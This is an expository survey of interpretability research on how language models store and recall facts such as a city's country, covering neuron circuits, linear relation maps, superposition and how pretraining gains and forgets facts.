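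They picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, choosing those whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues' graph had the same categories, even though the two teams studied different models with different units. But some neurons fit their labels loosely. According to the descriptions, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has to do with words ending in "un".

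Arora and colleagues also changed how strongly each group of neurons fired, because a description alone doesn't show how a neuron affects the answer. They multiplied the activations by a number between −4 and 4. Zero switches a neuron off, and a negative number reverses its activation. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The model evidently still had the second relation, "has capital", but no longer had the state to apply it to. Changing the other groups also altered the top answer, except for the "state" group.

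They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of the same kind. Changing the strength of this neuron alone could make the model name the state instead of its capital for most of them. For the Dallas question, for example, "Texas" could become a more likely answer than "Austin". This fits the idea that the model finds the state first and the capital second, and it puts part of the second step in a late MLP layer, much as Lv and colleagues proposed.

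Arora and colleagues hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the high-scoring neurons for the graph, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit is still too big for a person to interpret easily. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph can show what a head carried from "Dallas", but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

### Several readable paths to one fact

The Dallas study follows the neurons that matter most for an answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, posted on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined how much a model's recall of a fact depends on any one neuron. They found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several paths that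 a person can interpret.

Earlier researchers had often judged a neuron by the inputs that made it fire, and those inputs seemed to have little in common. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at the vector that a neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both after a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and after a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

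Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. It is therefore reasonable to add up the outputs of neurons from different layers, as in the worked example above.

A model might recall Ottawa's country through several paths, with some neurons adding "Canada" directly, others adding something about Ontario, and others making country names in general more likely. This example is hypothetical, and no one has traced such a circuit. But if Ottawa resembles the facts that Shone and Dunlap examined, a miss is more likely to come from weak overall support for "Canada", or strong support for another answer, than from one faulty neuron.

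This may be consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that a single neuron could change the answer to most of their questions. That neuron affected whether the model answered with a state or a capital, for many different states. The model could have one strong neuron for "give a capital" and still spread the link between Texas and Austin over many neurons. Neither study tests this directly. Arora and colleagues could also double the neuron's activation, which is a different intervention from switching it off.

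Other researchers have also become more optimistic about neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the company Goodfire, that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Their co-author Nick Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

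Neel Nanda, a co-author of the additive account, told the reporter that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. An incomplete picture may be good enough for facts with a wide margin. But in the invented Ottawa example, Canada leads by only 0.7, so a few small, unidentified contributions could decide the answer.

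### When removing a component changes nothing

Many of these experiments disable part of the model and measure how much worse the answer gets. A component can look irrelevant in such a test because another one compensates for its loss.

Suppose one subject head adds 1.5 to the logit of "Canada", and a second head adds nothing as long as the first is working. A researcher switches off the first head. This changes the vector that reaches later layers, which causes the second head to add 1.2. The logit of "Canada" drops by only 0.3, so the first head looks unimportant even though it supplied 1.5 in the normal run. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found heads like the second one, called backup heads, in a small version of GPT-2. They used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the model has to supply "Mary".

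Direct logit attribution avoids this mistake because it measures the normal run without switching anything off. It would assign the full 1.5 to the first head, but zero to the backup head. To find the backup, the researcher would have to switch off the first head and measure the others again, or switch off both heads together. Checking every pair soon takes a lot of computation, as a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs.

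Backups could also explain part of what Shone and Dunlap found. If a fact survives the loss of many neurons, many neurons may have been supporting it all along, or others may have become more active after the loss. Similarly, the "state" group in the Dallas circuit may be unimportant to the answer, or another part of the model may have compensated when Arora and colleagues changed it.

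## Do parallel facts share machinery, or is each looked up separately?

A language model may have learned a general "country of" operation that takes any city and returns its country. It would then use the same mechanism to recall that Paris is in France and that Ottawa is in Canada. Or it may store a separate entry for each city, like a phone book, in which case the two facts may have little in common beyond their grammar, and neither can be worked out from the other.

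A model that gets Paris right and Ottawa wrong is puzzling only if it has a general operation for finding a city's country. A calculator that returns 9 for the square root of 81 has a working square-root function, so it would be very odd if it returned 11 for the square root of 64. But if the model looks up each fact separately, like a number in a phone book, one can be wrong while another is right.

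But a general operation can't work out Ottawa's country from the name alone, as it can work out a square root from the number 64. The weights must also store something specific to Ottawa, so the general operation could account for only part of the recall. To find out how large that part is, researchers have taken numbers from a model's run on one subject and tested whether they also work for another.

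### One step from country to capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, recalls capitals. They gave it a worked example about France and Paris, followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Like Geva and colleagues, they used the model's final matrix to read the vector at the last position at intermediate layers. Just before layer 19, the highest-scoring token was "Poland". After the MLP in layer 19 added its output, the highest-scoring token was "Warsaw".

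They then took the vector that this MLP had added and used it in place of the outputs of the last few MLP layers in runs whose prompts had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt was "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". With the vector in place, it gave "Beijing". Across all countries, the right capital rose on average from about 10th place to about 3rd among the model's predictions, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector also worked on US states, whose capitals rose from about 17th place to 4th.

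Since the vector is the same every time, it can't contain the name of any particular capital. Adding it to the vector for Poland leads to Warsaw only if Warsaw already lies in that direction from Poland, and the same goes for Beijing and China. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) had reported this pattern in much simpler systems that give each word one fixed vector, where Paris − France + Italy comes out near Rome. The step from country to capital is shared, but the link between China and Beijing depends on where their own vectors lie. (The additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues describe is a different use of addition.)

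For about 37% of countries, the vector had no real effect. The country's own name usually remained the model's top prediction, though an unrelated city sometimes replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues believe that the model had only a weak link between these countries and their capitals, perhaps because its training text seldom mentioned them, but they didn't test this explanation. The effect on capitals was also much weaker in GPT-J, a larger model, so its strength may depend partly on the model or the choice of layers.

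This is also harder to apply to "Ottawa is in", because Canada has many cities, whereas each country has one capital. Merullo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three relations that aren't one-to-one, including people's nationalities, and found no sign of it. Geometry gives a reason to expect this. If the same step led exactly from Ottawa to Canada and from Toronto to Canada, Ottawa and Toronto would need identical vectors, and the model couldn't tell them apart.

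### A relation as a matrix

Multiplying by a matrix avoids this problem because it can discard the differences between two vectors and keep what they have in common. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model's handling of a relation comes close to this formula, which they call a linear relational embedding:

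o ≈ W s + b

The vector s comes from the subject's last token, partway through the model. The vector o comes from the last position in the final layer, and the model predicts the answer from it. The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation, so Ottawa, Toronto and Paris would all use the same W and b, each with a different s.

Hernandez and colleagues didn't train W. They calculated it from the model itself. For one example, such as Paris, they measured how fast each number in o changes as each number in s changes. These rates form a matrix, the Jacobian, written ∂o/∂s. They then averaged over eight examples of the relation:

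W = average of ∂o/∂s

b = average of (o − (∂o/∂s) s)

A formula based on one city would be exact for that city and usually less accurate for cities with less similar vectors. Averaging makes it less dependent on any one city. The resulting W gets the direction of change in o about right but underestimates its size, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

They then applied the formula to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's. From a collection of more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations, they kept only those the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model on most subjects. For a country's capital, it matched 84% to 87% of the time, depending on the prompt's wording.

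A formula can match a model's answers without describing anything the model does. To check, they ran the formula backwards to calculate how the subject's vector would have to change to produce a different answer o′:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the edits used an approximate inverse, because the exact one amplifies noise. Adding Δs to the vector for the trumpeter Miles Davis made GPT-J continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". For capitals, such edits worked at least 92% of the time. These results are much stronger evidence than the match alone, because the formula predicted the effect of changing the model's vectors.

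The formula did much worse when s was the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added information to it. The shared map can therefore produce Canada only after earlier layers have added information to the vector for Ottawa.

Other relations hardly fit the formula. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched GPT-J's answer more than 6% of the time, even though the model could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The fit tended to be worst for relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer, so it may use a more complicated procedure over several layers. Later work also links linearity to how often facts appear in training text.

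*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between forms of a word, the matrix does nearly as well without b. But these tests cover only relations for which someone has compiled a list of facts, as *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. For our relation, Hernandez and colleagues had only 27 pairs of cities and countries, and they used eight of them for each estimate.

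The map can also give the right answer when the model doesn't. Hernandez and colleagues used prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then left the same sentence unfinished. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of these cases, while the map, applied to the subject's vector, ranked it first in 54%. So in many cases the subject's vector held the fact in a form the shared map could use, even though the model gave another answer.

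### From Indianapolis to India

One map for all cities can still be wrong about a particular city. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, compared the prompts "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of" in Llama 3 models. They put 10,000 different words in place of X and recorded the logits of a selection of cities after the first prompt and of countries after the second. On half of the words, they fitted this map:

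country logits ≈ W × city logits + b

On the other half, the predicted and actual country logits had a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. For unrelated attributes, such as city and gender, the correlation was low.

This W relates one set of outputs to another, so its entries are easier to interpret than those of Hernandez and colleagues' matrix. Each entry is how much the predicted logit for one country rises as the logit for one city rises. For 42% of cities, the largest entry was for the correct country. The table shows the three largest entries for each of four cities.

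| City | Countries with the largest entries |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | China, Italia, Albania |
| Oslo | CCCP (the Soviet Union), Norway, Kosovo |
| Seattle | Uruguay, Serbia, Kosovo |
| Indianapolis | India, Indonesia, France |

A map can evidently predict a model's outputs well overall and still match many cities to the wrong country. Spelling seems to be one cause. In another error, the map matched Indonesia, which was wrongly included in the list of cities, to India. Peng and colleagues attribute this to superficial similarity. Larger models had more accurate maps.

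These errors affected what models learned. When the researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on statements that someone lives in a city, it also shifted to the right country 53.7% of the time, compared with under 1% by chance. But learning that someone lived in Indianapolis made it name India, and an Australian city made it name Canada. The map wasn't the only cause of error. Helsinki had a large entry for Finland but still led to Sweden, which the model was already more likely to name.

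W summarises how two sets of outputs vary together, so it needn't exist as a component inside the model. Peng and colleagues found a clue to where the pattern comes from. They replaced nearly everything between Llama's input and output vectors with an averaging step and one small network, and trained that network on matching statements about cities and countries. When they taught it that a new person lived in Shanghai, Tokyo or Paris, it named the right country 98% of the time. When they instead trained it on scrambled pairs, with Shanghai in Japan and Tokyo in France, the figure fell to 23%. The network generalised the real pairs much better than the false ones, which suggests that the vectors for "Shanghai" and "China" already had something in common.

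### Fifteen hundred athletes

In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the early layers that produce such vectors in Pythia-2.8B. They tried to work out how the model looks up an athlete's sport, using prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

They found that early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Early MLP layers then detect the combination and add information about the person. A simple linear projection can then extract the sport. Combining the parts matters because "Jordan" alone could refer to many people. The same would apply to a city whose name takes several tokens.

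But the team couldn't explain the lookup itself. It was spread over several MLP layers, and they couldn't trace it to particular neurons. They also found no intermediate steps that a person could interpret.

They argue that there may be no shared machinery to find. Suppose each city belonged to one of 195 equally likely countries and its name gave no clue which. A list of the answers would need log₂ 195, or about 7.6, bits per city, and no rule could shorten it. A network that had memorised the list could spread it over its weights in any way that gave the right outputs. They therefore recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors that come out of it.

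Failing to find structure is weak evidence that none exists, and the team says it can't rule some out. They also studied only one relation with three possible answers, in one fairly small model. Their argument also assumes that place names are more arbitrary than they are. Someone who has never heard of a town can guess from the ending "-grad" that it's more likely to be in Russia than in Peru. A model can pick up such hints too, but they can mislead it, as with Indianapolis.

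Yao and colleagues (2024) studied what they call knowledge circuits, the sets of attention heads, MLP layers and connections that together produce a fact. They found some heads that respond mainly to the relation and others that move information about the subject, so parallel facts probably share some components. But two facts can use different neurons in the same MLP layer, so a circuit made of whole layers can't show how much they share.

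### Putting the facts in the city's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact construction that combines separate entries with a shared operation. The model stores all the facts about a subject in that subject's vector, and a small MLP selects the one needed to answer the question.

In their construction, the vector has one block of numbers for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. Suppose that Ottawa's vector has a block for its country and a block for its river, with invented codes of three digits:

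Ottawa = (1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1)

When the question is about the country, the relation adds 0 to the first block and −1 to every number in the second. The vector becomes (1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0). The MLP then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives (1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0), so only the code for Canada remains. If Paris has the vector (0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0), the same steps produce (0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0), the code for France. Nothing in the selector is specific to either city or either country.

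Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a model can store R facts about each of N subjects if its vectors have this many numbers:

d = 6R log N + 1

The length of each vector grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from a thousand subjects to a million only about doubles it. Every subject still needs its own vector, though, and the total number of weights is similar to that of a model that keeps its facts in the MLP.

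A proof that a model could work this way leaves open whether training would produce such a model. An experiment tested this with small one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. After training, a linear map for each relation could recover the right answers almost perfectly from the vectors of subjects not used to fit it.

In their most telling experiment, they replaced all the facts at once. They invented new random facts, calculated subject vectors to encode them, and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. The model recalled many of the new facts without further training. An MLP that had memorised the old facts couldn't have done this, so the MLP must have learned to select from whatever the subject vector contained.

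Other models in the experiment were trained with their subject vectors fixed at random starting values. These models could still memorise every fact, but for 16 relations they needed vectors of 512 numbers, while models with trainable vectors needed only 128. The replacement experiment failed almost completely on the models with fixed vectors. A transformer can therefore store facts in either place, and in this experiment where it stored them depended on whether training could adjust the subject vectors.

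When the vectors were too short, most of the models' errors were facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if a model asked for Ottawa's country had named its river. With 48 numbers per vector, the models answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of their errors were of this kind. They rarely gave an answer that belonged to a similar subject. A large language model may fail differently, because in the small models every relation drew on the same pool of answers, whereas a real question about a country rules out rivers as answers.

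Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same kind of vectors in real language models. On facts from Wikipedia that three Llama and Qwen models knew, a linear map from the subject's vector predicted the first token of the answer 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the models, and less well on those from the start. This fits the idea that early layers build up the subject's vector, but the researchers didn't intervene in these models, so they haven't shown that the models use the information the maps extracted.

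### A shared operation on separate vectors

Most of this evidence fits a model that learns a vector for each city separately and then applies much the same operation to all of them. The early layers would look up the city's vector, and the later layers would apply the shared operation to it.

The following invented example shows how such a model could get one city right and another wrong. Suppose that enriched city vectors have two numbers, x and y, and that the shared operation calculates Canada's lead over the United States like this:

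lead = 3x − 2y

If Toronto's vector is (2.0, 0.5), Canada scores 5.0 higher than the United States. If Ottawa's vector is (0.6, 1.0), Canada scores 0.2 lower, and the model places Ottawa in the United States. The model applies the same operation to both vectors. Getting Toronto or Paris right shows that the operation works on that city's vector, but it is little evidence that it works on Ottawa's.

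Jang and colleagues' experiment with fictional capitals supports this reading. Practicing other facts in several wordings helped a model retrieve the new capitals from a list prompt, which we wouldn't expect if each fact were looked up entirely separately.

But a shared operation may work only for certain kinds of prompt, since the model without that practice never succeeded at the list. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts often appear in one format and not in another, which also suggests this. "The country of Ottawa" may therefore share more machinery with "the country of Paris" than with a true-or-false question about Ottawa.

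Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that parallel facts share machinery. Researchers haven't found a shared linear map for chief executives, so those facts may depend on a more complicated operation or on separate links. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose own weights linked a subject to its answer, so the part of the model that is supposed only to extract facts also stores some of them separately. A shared operation can also work better for some subjects than for others. Peng and colleagues' map worked for many cities, but its entries for Indianapolis were wrong.

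The idea that misses come from weak subject vectors is also still mostly an inference. Hernandez and colleagues tested their formula on facts that GPT-J got right, and Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the Wikipedia facts whose answers the models ranked in their top three. Merullo and colleagues came closer to studying failure when their vector had no effect on some countries, but those failures followed an intervention. A more direct test would take cities that a model places in the wrong country and check whether the shared map also fails on their vectors. If it did, the problem would be the vector or its fit with the map. If the map gave the right country, the problem would be later in the model.

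### How so many entries fit

A model that keeps something separate for every city, athlete and company needs a lot of room. It could find that room through superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. The hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

A vector of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three directions can fit if they are 120 degrees apart, but each then overlaps with the others by cos 120°, or −0.5, so reading one also picks up a lot of the others. With more dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and a model can fit in many more than 4,096 directions if it tolerates the slight interference that overlaps of that size cause.

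The team at Google DeepMind expected facts to be especially suitable for packing into shared neurons. There are always more facts to learn, so a model gains from compressing them. Ottawa and Paris also occupy different positions in a text, so the model never has to look up both at the same position. The two lookups can therefore use some of the same neurons without interfering with each other.

If facts are packed this way, a single neuron may help to look up many unrelated subjects, and studying it alone would reveal little. In autumn 2026, Tigges and colleagues disputed this view with results from a recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations for each input raised prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. One of them had to do with Colorado and, rarely, with tornadoes.

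A neuron for Colorado would fall between a general operation and an entry for one city, since it could help with Denver, Boulder and every other place in the state. If cities get much of their vectors from neurons like this, the entry for Ottawa may consist largely of parts it shares with Toronto and Montreal, with the combination of parts and their strengths specific to Ottawa. The stored facts would then be easier to interpret than the athlete study suggested. Superposition would still be possible, since interpretable neurons can add overlapping vectors to the residual stream.

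Nanda's warning about incomplete pictures matters more for rare facts than for common ones. The 2.9% is an average over all the text in the test, most of which doesn't depend on obscure facts. That average would look the same whether losing the weak activations made every prediction slightly worse or left most predictions intact but stopped the model from recalling which country a few little-known towns are in.

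## Why does training store one fact more firmly than another?

Even a model with a good general method for finding a city's country needs an entry for each city, which training builds from mentions of that city in the text. English text mentions Paris far more often than Ottawa, which is one reason the Paris entry would be firmer. But two facts mentioned equally often may not be stored equally firmly, because the result also depends on how the mentions are worded and what the model learns between them.

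### What one mention does

When the training text reads "in Ottawa, Canada", the training algorithm changes the weights to make "Canada" more probable. Let p be the probability that the model gave to "Canada", and q the probability that it gave to some other token. If the algorithm could change the logits directly, one step would change them like this:

change in the logit of "Canada" = η (1 − p)

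change in the logit of the other token = −η q

Training adjusts the model to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The size of each adjustment depends on the slope of −log p and on the learning rate η. A bad prediction therefore leads to a big change, while another mention of "Canada" changes the model little if it already gives that word a high probability.

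In an invented example, the only two candidates are "Canada" and "America", and the learning rate η is 0.5. If "Canada" starts at a probability of 5%, one mention raises it to 12%, four to 56% and ten to 86%.

Training stores a fact by changing weights that the model also uses for everything else. Between two mentions of Ottawa, the model may train on billions of tokens about other things, and some of the resulting updates will undo part of what it learned about Ottawa.

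### Gaining a fact and losing it again

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how OLMo learned new facts during training. OLMo's developers had published its training text and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training from a saved copy and added the passages to the normal text. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical words, another 40 appeared ten times in varying words, and the last 40 appeared once. Repetitions were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

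For each passage, Chang and colleagues tracked the probability the model assigned to the final phrase in 15 test sentences. Some sentences copied the passage, some reworded it, and some combined details from different parts of it. The probability rose soon after each exposure to the passage, then fell until the next one. This suggests that a model learns a fact by accumulating many small gains, minus what it loses between exposures.

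The losses were quite regular. The share of the gain that the model still had, R, changed with the number of steps t since its peak:

change in R ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their numbers only make sense in base 10. For the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. If a is 0.2, the model loses 20 percentage points of its gain between step 10 and step 100, and another 20 between step 100 and step 1,000, so forgetting slows over time.

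They extended these lines to the point where the gain would be gone. For the 7-billion-weight model, that point came after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion further tokens, depending on the test and the stage of training. They argue that a model can't learn a fact whose mentions are further apart than this, however long training lasts, because it loses each gain before the next mention. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens and a training run of 2.5 trillion, a fact would need about 25 evenly spaced mentions. The training text mentions Ottawa's country far more often than that, but it may not mention the country of some villages often enough.

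The threshold is a rough estimate. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting over about 6 billion tokens, so they had to extrapolate by a factor of more than ten. They also measured probabilities rather than answers, and they expect the real threshold to depend on factors such as how many similar facts the text contains.

In one study, a larger model learned more from each exposure to a fact than a version with 1 billion weights did. But the larger model learned no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. Longer training therefore seems to help mainly by showing the model more facts more often, not by making it learn faster.

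Repeating a passage word for word produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, but the model usually forgot what it learned from repetition faster, so the two methods ended up about equal. I would not rely on that difference in forgetting.

 It disappeared when the researchers trained with smaller batches.

### Five biographies are better than one

Varied wording makes a much bigger difference when the test is a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on short biographies of everyone, taught them to answer questions about half the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

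When the training data had only one biography per person, the models could recite it but usually couldn't answer questions about it. A companion paper with the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7%. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with their sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to more than 96.6%. Using larger models or training longer on the single biographies did not raise accuracy to that level.

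Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, the vector at the end of a person's name contained nearly all of that person's attributes. Models trained on only one biography per person also tied the attributes to other words in the text. If a model had read about Ottawa only in the sentence "Ottawa, the seat of Parliament, is in Canada", it might similarly learn to predict "Canada" from "Parliament". It would then complete that sentence correctly but fail on "Which country is Ottawa in?", because the question doesn't mention Parliament.

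Real training text makes facts easier to recall than the text in this experiment did, since it contains questions and answers as well as biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. The models also got better at answering questions about people with only one biography when the training text included varied biographies of other people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities. Training on a lot of text about Paris could therefore improve a model's recall of Ottawa's country.

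### How much fits into the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can hold in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each of their invented people took about 47.6 bits to describe, not counting the name. They used the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct names and attributes to calculate how many bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of weights.

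Researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on facts about up to 20 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per weight. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best stored about 1 bit per weight. Every statement of a fact counts as an appearance, whatever its wording, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages could expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times.

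Other estimates are in the same range. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per weight from Morris and colleagues. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes.

Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why a model fails to recall that Ottawa is in Canada. Picking one of 195 countries takes 7.6 bits, so at 2 bits per weight, storing Ottawa's country takes the capacity of about four weights. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

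But a model also uses capacity to store things that people don't care about. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk. This cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20 for facts with 100 exposures, 3 for facts with 300, and only 1.3 for facts with 1,000. Junk thus harms moderately rare facts far more than common ones, which would widen any gap between Ottawa and Paris.

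Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had learned by themselves to store marked text preferentially. If this carries over to real training, a fact from a source with a recognisable style, such as an encyclopedia, could be stored more firmly than an equally frequent fact from scattered web pages.

### The plateau before recall

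A model may retain almost nothing from early mentions of a fact because it can't yet use them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on similar biographies and tested them on each person throughout training, always with wordings the models had not seen for that person.

The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which birth cities occurred most often. Their scores then stopped improving for a long time before the models began to learn which city belonged to which person. With more people in the data, each person appeared less often, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

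Attention was changing during the plateau even though the scores were not. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model with attention patterns taken from a later stage of another model's training. If the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Their explanation is that training can correct the entry for a name after a wrong prediction only if attention already connects the position where the model predicts the answer to that name. Until then, the algorithm spreads the correction over irrelevant words. A mention of "Ottawa is in Canada" would therefore do little for the entry for Ottawa until an attention head connects "in" to "Ottawa".

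The researchers then made some people more common than others by giving the person at rank i a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and a larger α favours those at the top. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. A few common names apparently give the model enough repetition to build its recall circuit, which it can then use for everyone else. But after the plateau, uneven data slowed learning overall, because the rarest people appeared so seldom.

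Zucchet and colleagues combined the advantages of uneven and even training by training on a small group of people first and then on everyone equally. Ordinary training text stays uneven throughout, so common facts help build mechanisms that rare facts can use, but they also keep receiving most of the updates.

These models had 44 million weights and were trained only on biographies. A large model probably passes its plateau for countries very early, so the plateau may hardly matter for a city like Ottawa.

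### Following real facts through training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested OLMo-7B on 160 real facts, using 40 versions saved during training and the finished model. Their prompts included "Canada has the capital city of" and, for 14 cities, "is part of the country of". They report accuracy for groups of facts, so we can't tell from their main results when the model learned the fact about Canada.

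Facts in the group Hakimi and colleagues call location-based reached 80% accuracy after about 104 billion tokens. Facts whose answer is a person, such as a company's chief executive or a film's director, reached it after about 293 billion. By then the right name was usually among the model's top ten guesses, but the model still had to learn to rank it first. They think names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places. That seems plausible, particularly because the location group also includes athletes' sports and countries' official languages, which have few possible answers too.

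Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads contributed to each prediction. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024 between the first saved stage and the finished model. At first, most active heads were general, meaning that they contributed, on average, to more than a tenth of the tokens in a sentence. Later, more heads contributed mainly to the answers for one relation or a single fact.

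The heads that served single facts changed most. Only about a fifth of the heads that had this role at either the last of the 40 stages or in the finished model had it at both points. The model trained on nearly 2 trillion tokens between them, so the turnover was slower than it sounds. But a model can keep giving the right answer while the components that produce it change. Hakimi and colleagues found the MLP layers more stable, which fits the idea that they hold much of the stored knowledge.

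Frequency also affects the form in which a model stores a relation. Researchers studied three models, comparing how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text with how often an edit based on Hernandez and colleagues' linear map changed the model's answer as intended. The pairs had to appear together about 1,100 times in GPT-J's training text, 2,000 times in OLMo-7B's and 4,400 times in the smaller OLMo-1B's for the edits to succeed more than 90% of the time on average. The link between frequency and successful edits held throughout training, so it was not just a by-product of the model getting better overall.

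These counts are averages for whole relations, and some relations became linear at lower counts. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that a model must be trained on a good deal of text about a relation before one simple map works for all of the relation's subjects, and that a smaller model must be trained on more.

### Learning the words without the fact

A model may not learn how two names are related even if they often appear together in its training data. "Ottawa" and "Canada" appear together in reports about hockey, trade and the weather, and a model can predict "Canada" near "Ottawa" without representing that Ottawa is in Canada.

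Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught Llama 3 and Gemma models the capitals of 20 fictional countries and the animal each capital is famous for. One set of texts stated the facts directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other set implied them by giving each of several cities a colour and then saying which colour the capital had, so the right city appeared near the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

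The models trained on the direct statements gave "Copperton" a high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" and practically the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned which words go together. The models trained on the indirect texts did distinguish the two prompts.

The table shows how the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights did on several kinds of question.

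| Kind of question | Direct statements | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison that uses the facts | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Ten wordings did not help the first model much, whereas five biographies were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li. The two results are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li asked simple questions, on which both of these models scored 100%. Varied wording can make a fact easy to retrieve with a direct question but still leave the model with little more than an association between words.

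Zhang and colleagues also reset the changed weights to their old values, layer by layer. To answer simple questions, the model trained on direct statements relied mainly on changes in the middle layers, while the model trained on indirect texts relied on changes in the lowest third, roughly where subject enrichment takes place.

These results all came from brief additional training on a few facts, and the effect may be weaker in a model's main training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn common facts properly there because those facts appear in many variations. A rare fact, which might appear in only a few stock phrases, is more likely to remain a mere association.

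### How neighbours cause an error, or repair one

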